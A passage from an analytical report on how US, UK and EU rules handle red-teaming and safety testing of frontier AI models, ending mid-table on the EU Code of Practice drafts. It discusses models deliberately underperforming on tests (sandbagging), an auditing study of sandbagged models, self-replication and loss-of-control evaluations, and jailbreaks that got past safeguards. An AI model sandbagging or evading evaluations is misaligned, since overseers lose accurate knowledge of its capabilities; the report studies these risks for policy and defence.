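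A duty that depended on section 3(k) alone would have been hard to apply, because nobody can be sure what a model can do before testing it. The order therefore told Commerce to set technical conditions, and supplied temporary ones based on the amount of computation used in training. Developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 basic arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

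The lower threshold is sensible for a specialised model that could be dangerous without being large. But it fits poorly with section 3(k), because a model trained almost entirely on genetic sequences has not learned from "broad data" and may not work across many contexts.

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them if the machines sat in one data centre with fast connections and could theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that limit, running at its theoretical maximum, could train a model up to the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

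An advantage of using computing power as the trigger is that a poor test result can't lower the figure. But the link between computing power and ability keeps shifting. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, noted that models were becoming more capable while needing less computing power. A fixed threshold would therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models each year unless Commerce updated it, as the order required.

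### Did the order require anyone to run a test?

The order probably did not require developers to red-team their models. The interim clause covered the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a developer that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons had no results to report. The order directed NIST to "enable" developers to red-team, but no clause required them to do it.

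Covington read the text differently, writing that the order "requires red-teaming and the reporting of information". The permanent part of the duty gives this reading some support. Developers must report a model's performance in tests based on NIST guidance, which seems to imply that every developer will run them. But this is weaker than an explicit requirement to test, and the order sets no minimum amount of testing. METR took the narrower view, supporting reports on hazardous capabilities "in cases where the developer has conducted relevant evaluations".

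On that reading, a company that tests less has less to report. The voluntary commitments partly made up for this. Signatories had promised to test, and Commerce could now demand the results, but other developers had made no such promise.

The order also let developers choose their testers, and it attached no consequence to a bad result. A company could report that its model helps people build weapons, describe its safeguards and release the model the next day without breaching the reporting clause. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said in an interview in Carrier Management (2024) that the government wanted to know that systems were safe before release and that "companies need to meet that bar", but the clause contains no such bar.

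The table puts the four sample findings to the definition and to the interim reporting duty.

| Finding | Does the definition of red-teaming cover a search for it? | Did a developer that found it have to report it under the interim list? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot writes discriminatory text | Yes, by name | No |
| A model helps a novice past a hard step towards a biological weapon | Yes, as a misuse risk | Yes |
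| An agent finds and exploits an unknown software flaw | Yes, as a misuse risk or an unforeseen behaviour | Yes |
| A model scores low on purpose when it notices a test | Probably, as an undesirable behaviour | Not clearly |

None of the answers in the last column required a developer to check whether a model had deliberately scored low on a test. A developer that missed this would report the reassuring result in good faith, and Commerce would have no way to tell that it was worthless.

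### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The order's authority over companies came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president secure supplies for national defence. The order didn't specify which part of the act it relied on, but Commerce later named section 705, which lets the president obtain information needed to administer the act, including for studies of whether US industry can support national defence.

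This legal basis helps explain why the order required companies to report test results. Section 705 is a power to collect information, so it suits a reporting duty much better than a duty to run tests or hold back an unsafe model.

Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, writes that before the order the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries, each ending in a long report. Commerce surveyed the AI industry this way in 1994. The order instead called for ongoing reporting with no end date.

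Critics called this an abuse of emergency powers. The libertarian Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) argued that AI was no emergency and that the reports would expose trade secrets and deter innovation. The foundation had earlier sued for government records on why the order invoked the act, after waiting about two months for a reply to its requests. That lawsuit, announced in *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach* (2024), did not ask a court to strike down the reporting duty.

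Bullock thought the legal objection was weak. Congress had broadened the act's definition of "national defense" over the years to include homeland security, energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure, and nothing in section 705 limits the government to one-off surveys. Presidents of both parties had used the act for purposes that had little to do with weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001.

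Bullock's argument about the text of the statute is stronger than the critics'. Their political point is harder to dismiss, since Congress had never voted on whether AI companies should report safety tests. In its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), even the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that backed the reports, urged Congress to authorise them explicitly.

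### The first requests, January 2024

Commerce had 90 days to impose the duty. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo announced at a Hoover Institution event that the department was preparing to survey companies under the Defense Production Act, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also handles export controls, sent the survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline and the same day the Americans for Prosperity Foundation filed its suit.

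The mandatory survey went to companies that the bureau had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use models. Three days later, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), the White House described it as compelling developers to report vital information, "especially AI safety test results". This was the first time the US government had ordered AI companies to hand over results that they had previously been free to withhold.

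### The proposed rule of September 2024

A single survey could not satisfy an order that asked for information "on an ongoing basis". On 9 September 2024 the bureau therefore proposed a permanent rule, which the Federal Register (2024) printed two days later. Reporting would have worked in steps:

1. Each quarter, a company would email the bureau if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months. The same applied to large computing clusters.
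2. The bureau would send the company questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. If the bureau wanted something clarified, the company would have seven.
4. A company with nothing further to report would confirm this for seven quarters in a row, after which it could stop.

The bureau left biological models for a later, separate survey. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It also wrote that the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule applied mainly to models that companies had not yet built.

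The bureau's questions had to cover the results of a model's performance in "relevant AI red-team testing" and any related safety measures. The proposal copied the order's definition of red-teaming almost word for word, including its reference to discriminatory outputs, but its binding text left out the four interim subjects and the reference to NIST guidance. The four subjects appeared only in the preamble, where the bureau explained why it needed the information.

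This left "relevant" without a definition. Under the definition of red-teaming, the binding text could have covered tests for bias. The preamble, however, cited the needs of the defence industry as the reason for the reports, and the bureau's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), described red-teaming as "testing for dangerous capabilities", with cyberattacks and weapons as its examples. The bureau probably did not plan to ask about discriminatory text. But its questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics, so without changing the rule it could have asked about such text, or about models that deliberately score low on tests.

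The rule didn't tie the reports to a model's release, either. Since a company had 30 days to answer questions, it could have released a model before the bureau saw any test results. But a law firm warned in a note on Mondaq (2024) that companies that failed to notify the bureau might be forced to hand over the information, face criminal prosecution, or both.

### Objections to the rule

Companies and their trade groups mostly accepted the reporting duty in principle but objected to the workload. The bureau had estimated 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology firms, called this a vast underestimate and asked for reports once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports because each one would require work from red-teaming staff, engineers, business forecasters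 and lawyers. Neither group offered its own estimate. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year and more time to answer, while OpenAI wanted the bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security.

The bureau had argued in advance that quarterly reports would keep its information timely and that a regular schedule would help companies plan. This seems reasonable for a technology that changes within months, but companies would have spent most of their effort answering the detailed questions, and the bureau could have asked fewer.

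In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), the think tank ITIF worried that the rule would put open-source AI at a disadvantage, and asked the bureau to consider adjusting the reports for such models.

Commenters on both sides worried about confidentiality. CCIA and the Chamber asked the bureau to exempt the reports from freedom-of-information requests, and CCIA thought ordinary email was too insecure for sending them. METR, which supported the rule, recommended end-to-end encryption. A report describing which models can help build weapons, and how their developers protect them, would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

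METR and the Future of Life Institute thought the bureau should ask for more in its red-teaming questions. METR wanted the binding text to restore the four interim subjects and refer to NIST's draft guidance. The bureau had also copied the order's wording in asking about steps to "improve performance on these red-team tests". METR proposed "improve safety" instead, because improved performance on a test of how well a model helps with biological weapons would mean the model was more dangerous.

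METR also showed how the bureau could make the results more comparable. For biology, it suggested that companies report scores on public question sets and the results of studies comparing people who plan a biological weapon with and without a model's help. Companies would also disclose how experienced the participants were, how long they had, and whether the developer had trained the model not to refuse harmful requests. Without that last detail, a reader might mistake refusals for a lack of knowledge.

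Chaudhry wanted the bureau to see the raw data, since companies tend to report averages, which can hide the one conversation in which a model gave a working answer. He also asked for anonymised profiles of the testers, covering their expertise and any financial ties to the developer, because non-experts who find nothing may create a false sense of security. Under his proposal, developers would report unforeseen dual-use abilities to the bureau within a week of discovering them, and employees would have a confidential channel for reporting risks.

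These proposals would have made the results easier to judge, but they covered only the reporting of tests. Even under all of them, a company could have told the bureau that it had run no test for biological weapons, though the bureau would then have known about the gap.

### The revocation and the missing results

Bullock predicted in October 2024 that the reporting requirements were "here to stay" unless the next administration scrapped them. Donald Trump won the presidential election the following month and revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025), from Bloomberg Government, reported that the revocation immediately halted the order's main safety and transparency requirements for developers. *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, from the professional association IAPP, said the halt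 covered both the proposed rulemaking and the duty to submit safety test results.

The Biden administration had never published a final version of the rule, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Agencies normally answer public comments when they issue a final rule, so the bureau never formally replied to the objections. Trump also froze unfinished regulations until his administration could review them. The group wrote that this paused a companion rule on cloud providers, which had reached the same stage. In February 2026 an unofficial tracker still listed the bureau's rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), as a proposal with no final version.

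The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act. Commerce could in principle have sent companies another survey under section 705, but it no longer had a presidential order to do so.

The January 2024 survey therefore seems to have been the only time companies reported under the duty. There is no sign that Commerce published any of the answers, even in summary. Publication was unlikely because, according to the proposed rule, section 705 forbids disclosing such answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. Companies could still publish their own test results, and some did, but outsiders could not compare these with what the companies had told the government.

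## US standards guidance and the first government tests

The 2023 executive order gave NIST, the US standards agency, until late July 2024 to write guidance, which NIST described as guidelines "for AI evaluation and red-teaming". NIST asked the public for advice in December 2023. In February 2024, experts from government, companies and universities met at Carnegie Mellon University to help, according to CMU's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024).

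The agency produced two voluntary documents that treat red-teaming differently. The Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) focuses more on what a system writes, while the misuse guidelines (AI 800-1) focus more on what a model can do and whether its protections work.

### The Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), known as the Generative AI Profile, adapts an earlier general guide on AI risk to systems that produce text, images and other content. It is meant for any organisation that builds, buys or uses such systems. NIST lists twelve risks:

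- information or capabilities useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning false statements that a model presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- leaks and misuse of personal data
- environmental damage from heavy computing
- harmful bias, and output that is too uniform
- unhealthy ways of relating to AI, such as over-reliance or emotional entanglement
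- damage to the integrity of information, including disinformation campaigns
- information security, including help with hacking and attacks on the AI system itself
- copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets
- obscene, degrading or abusive imagery
- components from suppliers that nobody can trace or vet

Seven of the twelve risks mainly concern a system's output. Only the weapons and hacking risks clearly call for dangerous-capability evaluations, and red-teaming could do little about environmental damage.

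NIST restricted the list to risks for which evidence already existed, and set aside "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. The list therefore omits self-replication and the evasion of human oversight, although the order had treated the latter as a mark of a dangerous model. NIST was cautious even about weapons, citing research in which language models gave minimal help beyond what a search engine offers. This was a defensible reading of the evidence in mid-2024, but a list restricted in this way will usually omit a dangerous ability until some model has it.

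The Profile adapts the order's definition of red-teaming but changes the examples of flaws to "inaccurate, harmful, or discriminatory outputs". This adds inaccuracy and drops unforeseen behaviour and misuse. NIST also classes red-teaming as "structured public feedback", alongside focus groups, surveys and field trials, which makes it look similar to consumer research. The Profile isn't only about the content of outputs, though, as it mentions stress-testing safeguards a few paragraphs later.

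NIST describes four kinds of red team. Members of the general public bring their own experience, and work better in large groups. Experts bring knowledge of a field such as medicine or cybersecurity. When experts are scarce, a combined team can have them check or rewrite prompts written by members of the public. People can also work with a generative model that helps carry out the attacks. This can cost less, but people and models may each be better at finding different harms. NIST doesn't match any kind of team to any of the twelve risks, so an organisation could follow the guidance while using a crowd of volunteers to test whether a model gives help with nerve agents.

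NIST acknowledged that existing methods of testing before release may be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to the setting where people will use the system. A model that passes a professional licensing exam isn't necessarily reliable in that profession, because the exam was written for humans. Jailbreak tests may not measure reliability systematically either. Small changes in a prompt can change a result, which widens the gap between laboratory scores and ordinary use. NIST therefore wanted organisations to analyse red-teaming results further before basing decisions on them.

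### The misuse guidelines

The US AI Safety Institute, a unit within NIST, published the first draft of AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), in the same month. The draft deals with people who deliberately use a powerful model to harm the public. It describes bias, discrimination and hallucination as important risks but does not address them, and refers readers to the Profile instead.

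The draft still covers some harmful content. Its examples of misuse include sexual images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Whether the guidelines cover a harm depends on whether somebody means to cause it, so they apply to a chatbot that makes abusive images on request but not to one that insults an ethnic group without being asked to.

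The software trade association SIIA asked the institute to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance for them existed yet. The AI Alliance, another industry group that commented, later wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The revised draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), adds advice for cloud companies, app stores and others besides the developer, along with appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. The institute also softened its July request that each developer identify a level of misuse risk it would consider unacceptable. In January it instead asked developers to plan protections for each worrying capability and to consider the risk in light of their own tolerance for it.

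The January draft is much more specific than the Profile about how to test. Put in order, its advice runs roughly like this:

1. Before training, the developer writes "threat profiles". Each describes who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, and where in that chain the model could help.
2. The developer runs cheap, often automated tests that could show that the model lacks a dangerous ability.
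3. If those tests are unclear or worrying, it runs more expensive and precise ones, with thorough elicitation that may include fine-tuning.
4. A red team tries to get past the safeguards.
5. The developer decides whether to release the model, change the release or delay it, and considers leaving a margin of safety for what attackers may learn later.

For the expensive tests, the institute describes "uplift studies", in which people attempt a task with a model's help. For instance, novices might troubleshoot a laboratory procedure, and testers would measure whether it worked. To avoid making a real weapon, the procedure can involve a harmless agent with similar properties, or a single difficult step. A model that does badly on one necessary step probably can't help with the whole process.

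This reasoning saves a lot of money, but it assumes that the model does its best on the tests. A model that deliberately scored low on the cheap tests could lead its developer never to run the expensive ones. Fine-tuning might expose the hidden ability, but in this sequence it may come too late. The draft doesn't treat deliberate underperformance as a separate risk.

### What red-teaming means in the misuse guidelines

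The glossary of the January draft repeats the order's definition of red-teaming, which includes discriminatory outputs. The draft's practical advice uses the term much more narrowly. Developers "evaluate" capabilities and "red-team" safeguards to find out whether a malicious person could get past them.

NIST wants the red team to have a defined goal and a measure of success. Its members should be able to succeed, and the developer should consider how independent they are and whether they have any incentive to fail. They should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. If real attackers would have more time or money, the developer can compensate by giving the testers extra access or splitting the task into easier parts. The developer can also test the model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product, which helps to distinguish a model that doesn't know an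 answer from one that refuses to give it.

The draft also covers independent researchers, whom the order had left out. It recommends that developers pay bounties for flaws and promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure policy.

Here is how the two documents treat the four sample findings.

| Finding | Generative AI Profile | Misuse guidelines |
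|---|---|---|
| A chatbot writes discriminatory text | Covered as harmful bias | Outside the scope |
| A model helps a novice past a hard step towards a biological weapon | Covered, with little on how to test for it | Covered, with detailed methods |
| An agent finds and exploits an unknown software flaw | Covered as information security | Covered, with detailed methods |
| A model scores low on purpose when it notices a test | Not covered | Not covered as a risk, though fine-tuning might expose it |

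NIST has finished the Profile, but the misuse guidelines, the more demanding of the two texts, are still a draft. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025. President Trump had by then revoked the order behind the draft, but this did not remove its whole legal basis, because the draft also cites an act of Congress on AI. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) calls the draft an active initiative as of August 2025.

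### The charge of security theatre

While NIST was still collecting advice, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether red-teaming was a "silver bullet" or "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. They examined six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its Gopher model, two by Anthropic on versions of Claude, and the public event at DEF CON. They also surveyed 104 research papers and read the public comments NIST had received.

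The six exercises were all called red-teaming but had little in common. Some looked for threats to national security and others for anything "harmful", and some ran only once while others ran in repeated rounds. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before release. People with little time returned to the kinds of harm that were easy to produce, so harder subjects could go untested. Researchers also disagreed about what the attacker can do. Some assumed a person who can only type prompts, and others assumed one who can tamper with a model's training data.

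The companies published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half of the cases. Every exercise found problems, and none led to a decision not to release the model. A developer can reasonably release a model after fixing its problems, but Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether anyone had fixed them, because companies gave few details of the repairs and no standard existed for reporting them. In one of the rare documented responses, OpenAI changed ChatGPT after researchers got it to reveal training data, but only once they had published their paper, 90 days after telling the company.

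Feffer and colleagues also sorted the papers by kind of risk. "Dissentive" risks, such as hate speech, are those where people disagree about what counts as harm. "Consentive" risks, such as leaks of private data, are those the researchers think nobody would accept in any context.

| Kind of risk studied | Papers |
|---|---|
| Dissentive | 69 |
| Consentive | 19 |
| Both | 14 |
| Neither fixed in advance | 2 |

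They think researchers spend too much effort on the disputed kind, partly because it teaches models to refuse harmless requests. The count is useful evidence that academic red-teaming was still mostly about contested content in early 2024. The categories are less reliable. Bomb instructions count as disputed because the information is easy to find elsewhere, while code for phishing attacks counts as agreed, even though security trainers often send staff fake phishing emails.

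The comments to NIST showed that companies were confused about red-teaming too. Google wrote that the term was "often used as a catch-all", and even firms experienced in red-teaming asked the agency for concrete guidance. OpenAI, Mozilla and others wanted NIST to distinguish between testing a model and testing the whole product built around it. Commenters disagreed about the role of outside testers. Google wanted guidance to require or recommend external red-teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible", but didn't explain how to judge feasibility. Civil society groups generally wanted outside testers involved from the start.

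Feffer and colleagues conclude that red-teaming as publicly described does more to "assuage regulators" than to solve a problem, and that treating it as an answer to every concern "verges on security theater". They accept that companies may do good work they don't disclose, and in all six cases red-teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But they object to relying on the word alone. If a law requires "red-teaming" without further detail, a 40-minute session with volunteers and a seven-month study by specialists both comply.

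They list questions that any red-teaming exercise should answer, such as which version of the model the team tested, how the team's resources compare with a real attacker's, and who has to fix the problems it finds. NIST's January 2025 draft asks developers to document several of the same things. This addresses much of the complaint about method, but not the complaint about accountability, because the draft is voluntary.

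### Who decides what is harmful, and who does the testing

Even with a better list of questions, someone must decide which of a model's answers are bad. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and two colleagues (2024) focus more on who makes that decision than on whether red-teaming works. All four work at Microsoft Research, and their essay draws on studies of content moderation, the removal of harmful posts from social media.

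Early social media companies had their own engineers judge what was harmful, and an informal rule was "Feel bad? Take it down". Their staff were unlike most of their users and underestimated harms to women and minorities. Gillespie and colleagues see AI companies repeating this, with each company writing its own list of harms, mostly in private, and testing for the harms its employees think of. The examples so far support their point that companies do this mostly in private, and the low agreement among Anthropic's reviewers in 2022 is also consistent with their argument.

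The essay also discusses the testers. Employees have job security but may be unable to refuse the work or speak publicly about it. Outside experts may be compensated with prestige or free access to models, and contract workers abroad have few protections. All of them may have to think like a trafficker or a racist for hours and read the model's responses. Research on content moderators has documented post-traumatic stress. Red-teamers may also suffer what psychologists call moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own values, because they have to invent the abuse as well as look at it. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence on red-teamers is still thin. They also doubt organisers' conclusions that an event was safe because nobody visited the therapists on call.

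None of the legal texts up to this point protects testers. This omission affects the quality of testing as well as fairness, because exhausted or frightened testers will avoid the worst subjects.

Gillespie and colleagues also complain that much red-teaming focuses on "ungrounded, existential risks" when present harms deserve the attention. But Feffer and colleagues found in their survey that published research dealt mostly with hate speech and similar content. Both could be right if the largest companies were moving towards testing for weapons and hacking risks while academics continued to test for harmful content.

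### Testing the model or the system around it

Majumdar and colleagues think red-teaming focuses too narrowly on the model, so they propose doing it at two levels. The lower level is the familiar search for flaws in a model. The upper level covers seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement, and starts with the question of whether the problem needs AI at all.

This argument is persuasive for agents, because whether a model that can exploit a software flaw does any damage depends on its tools, its network and who is watching the logs. A test of the model alone will miss most of that. The argument is much less helpful to a regulator. An inspector can check whether a company tried to break its safeguards and what happened, but would find it very hard to check whether the company sincerely questioned its own business plan. A legal duty to do so would probably produce mostly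 paperwork. Testing both models and products, as OpenAI and Mozilla wanted, is a more practical version of the same idea.

### Red-teaming as one input among several

Companies can best defend their red-teaming by claiming less for it. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, cite the security-theatre paper and agree that red-teaming is no panacea. A result describes one version of a model at one time, and companies update their models often. As models become more knowledgeable, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous. Publishing a new attack can also help others use it. Ahmad and colleagues therefore place external red-teaming alongside automated attacks, benchmarks, third-party assessments and research on a system's effects.

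They also describe how one-off discoveries become repeatable tests. Red-teamers found gaps in how DALL-E 3 handled misleading pictures, self-harm and other subjects. OpenAI used their prompts as seeds, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and used an automatic classifier to check that the system refused the requests or rewrote them safely. This partly answers the complaint that red-teaming is unstructured, because loose exploration can still lead to structured tests. It doesn't answer the complaint about consequences, as Ahmad and colleagues concede when they write that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks it finds.

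NIST then combined results from model testing, red-teaming and field testing in a pilot that it called the first of its kind (NIST, 2025). The pilot used both the judgements of expert annotators and the impressions of people who had tried the systems.

In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) doubt that testing more inputs can ever be enough. Even a simple computer program has too many paths to test them all, so testers infer its reliability from a sample. That inference is harder to make for a language model, because nobody knows how its errors are distributed across the things people might ask. The inference would fail completely if a model behaved well only during testing. Spelda and Stritecky argue that because the tools can't provide guarantees, companies' public safety claims serve to manage unease about AI development.

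This is a strong argument against guarantees. But Spelda and Stritecky add that policymakers demand guarantees, and they cite the 2023 US order as an example, although its reporting duty set no safety standard. Tests can show that a model is dangerous even if they can't prove it safe, so a government that wants to know about dangers has good reason to run some of its own.

### The first joint government tests

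On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after release. The institute would test them and suggest safety improvements, working closely with the UK AI Safety Institute. The agreements were voluntary and gave neither government the power to delay a release. They did let officials test the models themselves, whereas the executive order had only let them read what companies reported.

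The British institute had already tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024. The two institutes then tested an upgraded version together, followed by OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Both reports cover biology, cyberattacks and the ability to develop software and AI, and the Claude report also covers safeguards. Neither report includes tests for bias or offensive text.

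To test cyberattack skills, the US institute used 40 public exercises of the kind security students practise on, in which the player breaks into a program to find hidden text. The UK institute used 47 challenges, some public and some its own, graded by difficulty. The table gives its results at the level it called "cybersecurity apprentice". In each case the institutes compared the new model with several existing ones.

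| Cyber test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exercises | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK exercises, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |

On the US exercises, o1 beat every other model and solved three cryptography problems that none of them could, but it trailed on the British exercises. Both governments were testing for the same broad ability, and either result alone would have given a misleading idea of how o1 compared with other models. A legal threshold tied to a single test would have the same problem.

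The US institute tested models' ability to do AI development by asking them to improve other machine-learning systems. A score of 100% meant matching the best improvement that people had achieved. The upgraded Claude averaged 57%, compared with 48% for the best comparison model. The biology tests used questions about laboratory research, which is useful to both medicine and weapons makers. These tests were proxies, and no novices attempted a dangerous procedure.

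In the safeguard tests, the US institute used known jailbreaks and in most cases got the upgraded Claude to answer requests it should have refused. The UK institute added its own methods and routinely got past the protections. Both tested only the model's built-in safeguards, so the results don't show how well Anthropic's other defences, such as account monitoring, would have worked.

These tests would have been well suited to detecting an agent that exploits a software flaw, the third sample finding, although most of the exercises used deliberately planted flaws. They could have given a warning that a model might help a novice with a biological weapon, but they could not have measured that help directly. They would have missed discriminatory text, and nothing in the reports suggests that the testers checked for deliberately low scores.

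The institutes described their findings as preliminary because they had limited time and resources. They also published the findings after the models were released. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude on 22 October 2024, and the report followed on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the report followed on 18 December. The companies could act on the results before release, but outsiders could not tell whether they had.

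### What the UK institute tests for

The US institute became CAISI in 2025, with a changed mission. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February of that year. The UK government announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crimes including the production of child abuse images, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government thus explicitly removed one kind of content-harm testing from the institute's work and kept another, dividing them in much the same way as NIST's misuse guidelines.

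The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, sets out the programme with which it entered 2026. It tests for:

- chemical and biological abilities, including whether models help novices with laboratory work
- cyber abilities, from beginners' exercises to tasks that would need an experienced professional
- autonomy, including the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers
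- the strength of safeguards under expert attack
- loss of control, including whether models hide what they can do
- effects on society, such as political persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots

This list is wider than that of the 2024 joint tests, and the last item shows that the institute looks beyond weapons and hacking. Models have also become more capable, going from completing about one in ten apprentice-level cyber tasks to about half within two years. On simplified tests of the skills needed for self-replication, success rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though the institute doubted that models could yet self-replicate in real conditions. Safeguards improved but remained unreliable. The institute's testers got around those of every system they tried, but for biological misuse, the work needed to find a general jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two models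 released six months apart.

The institute has also studied sandbagging, in which a model does badly on a test on purpose, a problem the earlier texts left out. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one group of its researchers prepared five models, some of which they had trained to sandbag on certain tests. A second group couldn't reliably identify which ones. Studying the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Further training worked better, and a single correct example of the task could be enough to restore a model's full performance. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so a sudden improvement didn't prove that a model had been.

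## Which risks the EU rules require providers to test for

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to test their most capable models by trying to make them fail. The 2023 US order only required developers to report tests they had chosen to run.

The Act only defines "systemic risk" and gives some examples of what companies should look for. A voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. The Code's first draft, in November 2024, made testing for large-scale discrimination compulsory. By March 2025 the drafters had taken it off the compulsory list, and politicians who had negotiated the Act objected, as did civil society groups.

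### The duty to test

Article 55(1)(a) requires a provider, meaning a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, to evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods. The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks. Adversarial testing is the Act's term for tests that try to make a model fail. Annex XI, which lists the technical records that providers must keep, gives red-teaming as an example. These records cover the provider's evaluation strategies and results, and how it arranged for its own staff or outsiders to attack the model.

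The entry on adversarial testing in Annex XI begins with "where applicable". Any loophole this creates can't be large, because Article 55 requires the testing for every model with systemic risk.

The Act also has recitals, introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation but create no duties of their own. Under Recital 114, providers should evaluate a model, particularly before it first goes on the market, using internal or independent external testers "as appropriate". This leaves the choice of testers largely open, as the US order did. Unlike the order, however, Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to mitigate systemic risks as well as assess them, so a provider that discovers a serious danger can't lawfully leave it alone.

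### Which models the duty covers

The testing duty applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent.

The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US order. CSET lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in this class. A provider can contest the presumption by using evidence of its model's capabilities to show that it poses no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

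A fixed threshold is a poor fit for a definition based on the most advanced models, because GPT-4 will always be above 10^25, however far newer models surpass it. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its rules would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement reproduced with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. The Commission can change the number, but the Act as amended in July 2026 still uses 10^25.

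The number of models the rules cover also affects which risks are worth testing for. A model much less capable than the leading ones is unlikely to give a weapons maker anything new, but its outputs can still be discriminatory.

### What makes a risk systemic

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk by three conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
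- It can spread at scale across the value chain, for example from a model to the products that other companies build on it.

Fundamental rights in EU law include privacy and freedom from discrimination, so the second condition seems to bring risks to both within the Act. The first condition may still exclude them, because a weak model can discriminate as readily as a strong one. Most of the later dispute was about how to reconcile the two conditions.

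Recital 110 supports a broad reading. It refers to risks that "international approaches" had already identified, and its list covers all five areas in the White House commitments of July 2023, including bias and discrimination. It adds nuclear risks, loss of control over models, disinformation, harm to privacy, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. It also lists "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content", which fairly describes what Anthropic's crowdworkers were looking for in 2022.

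However, the recital describes risks that models "could" pose and doesn't require a test for each one. A provider reading only the Act would know it had to run adversarial tests but would have to work out for itself whether they should cover racist text.

### Discrimination in the first two drafts

The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the groups that drafted the Code. Hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part, and the first draft drew 354 responses. A provider can rely on an approved code to show that it complies with Article 55. Otherwise, it must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

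The table tracks the main risks across the drafts. "Must consider" means a signatory had to think about the risk when deciding what else to assess, but didn't necessarily have to test for it.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, winter 2024–25 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
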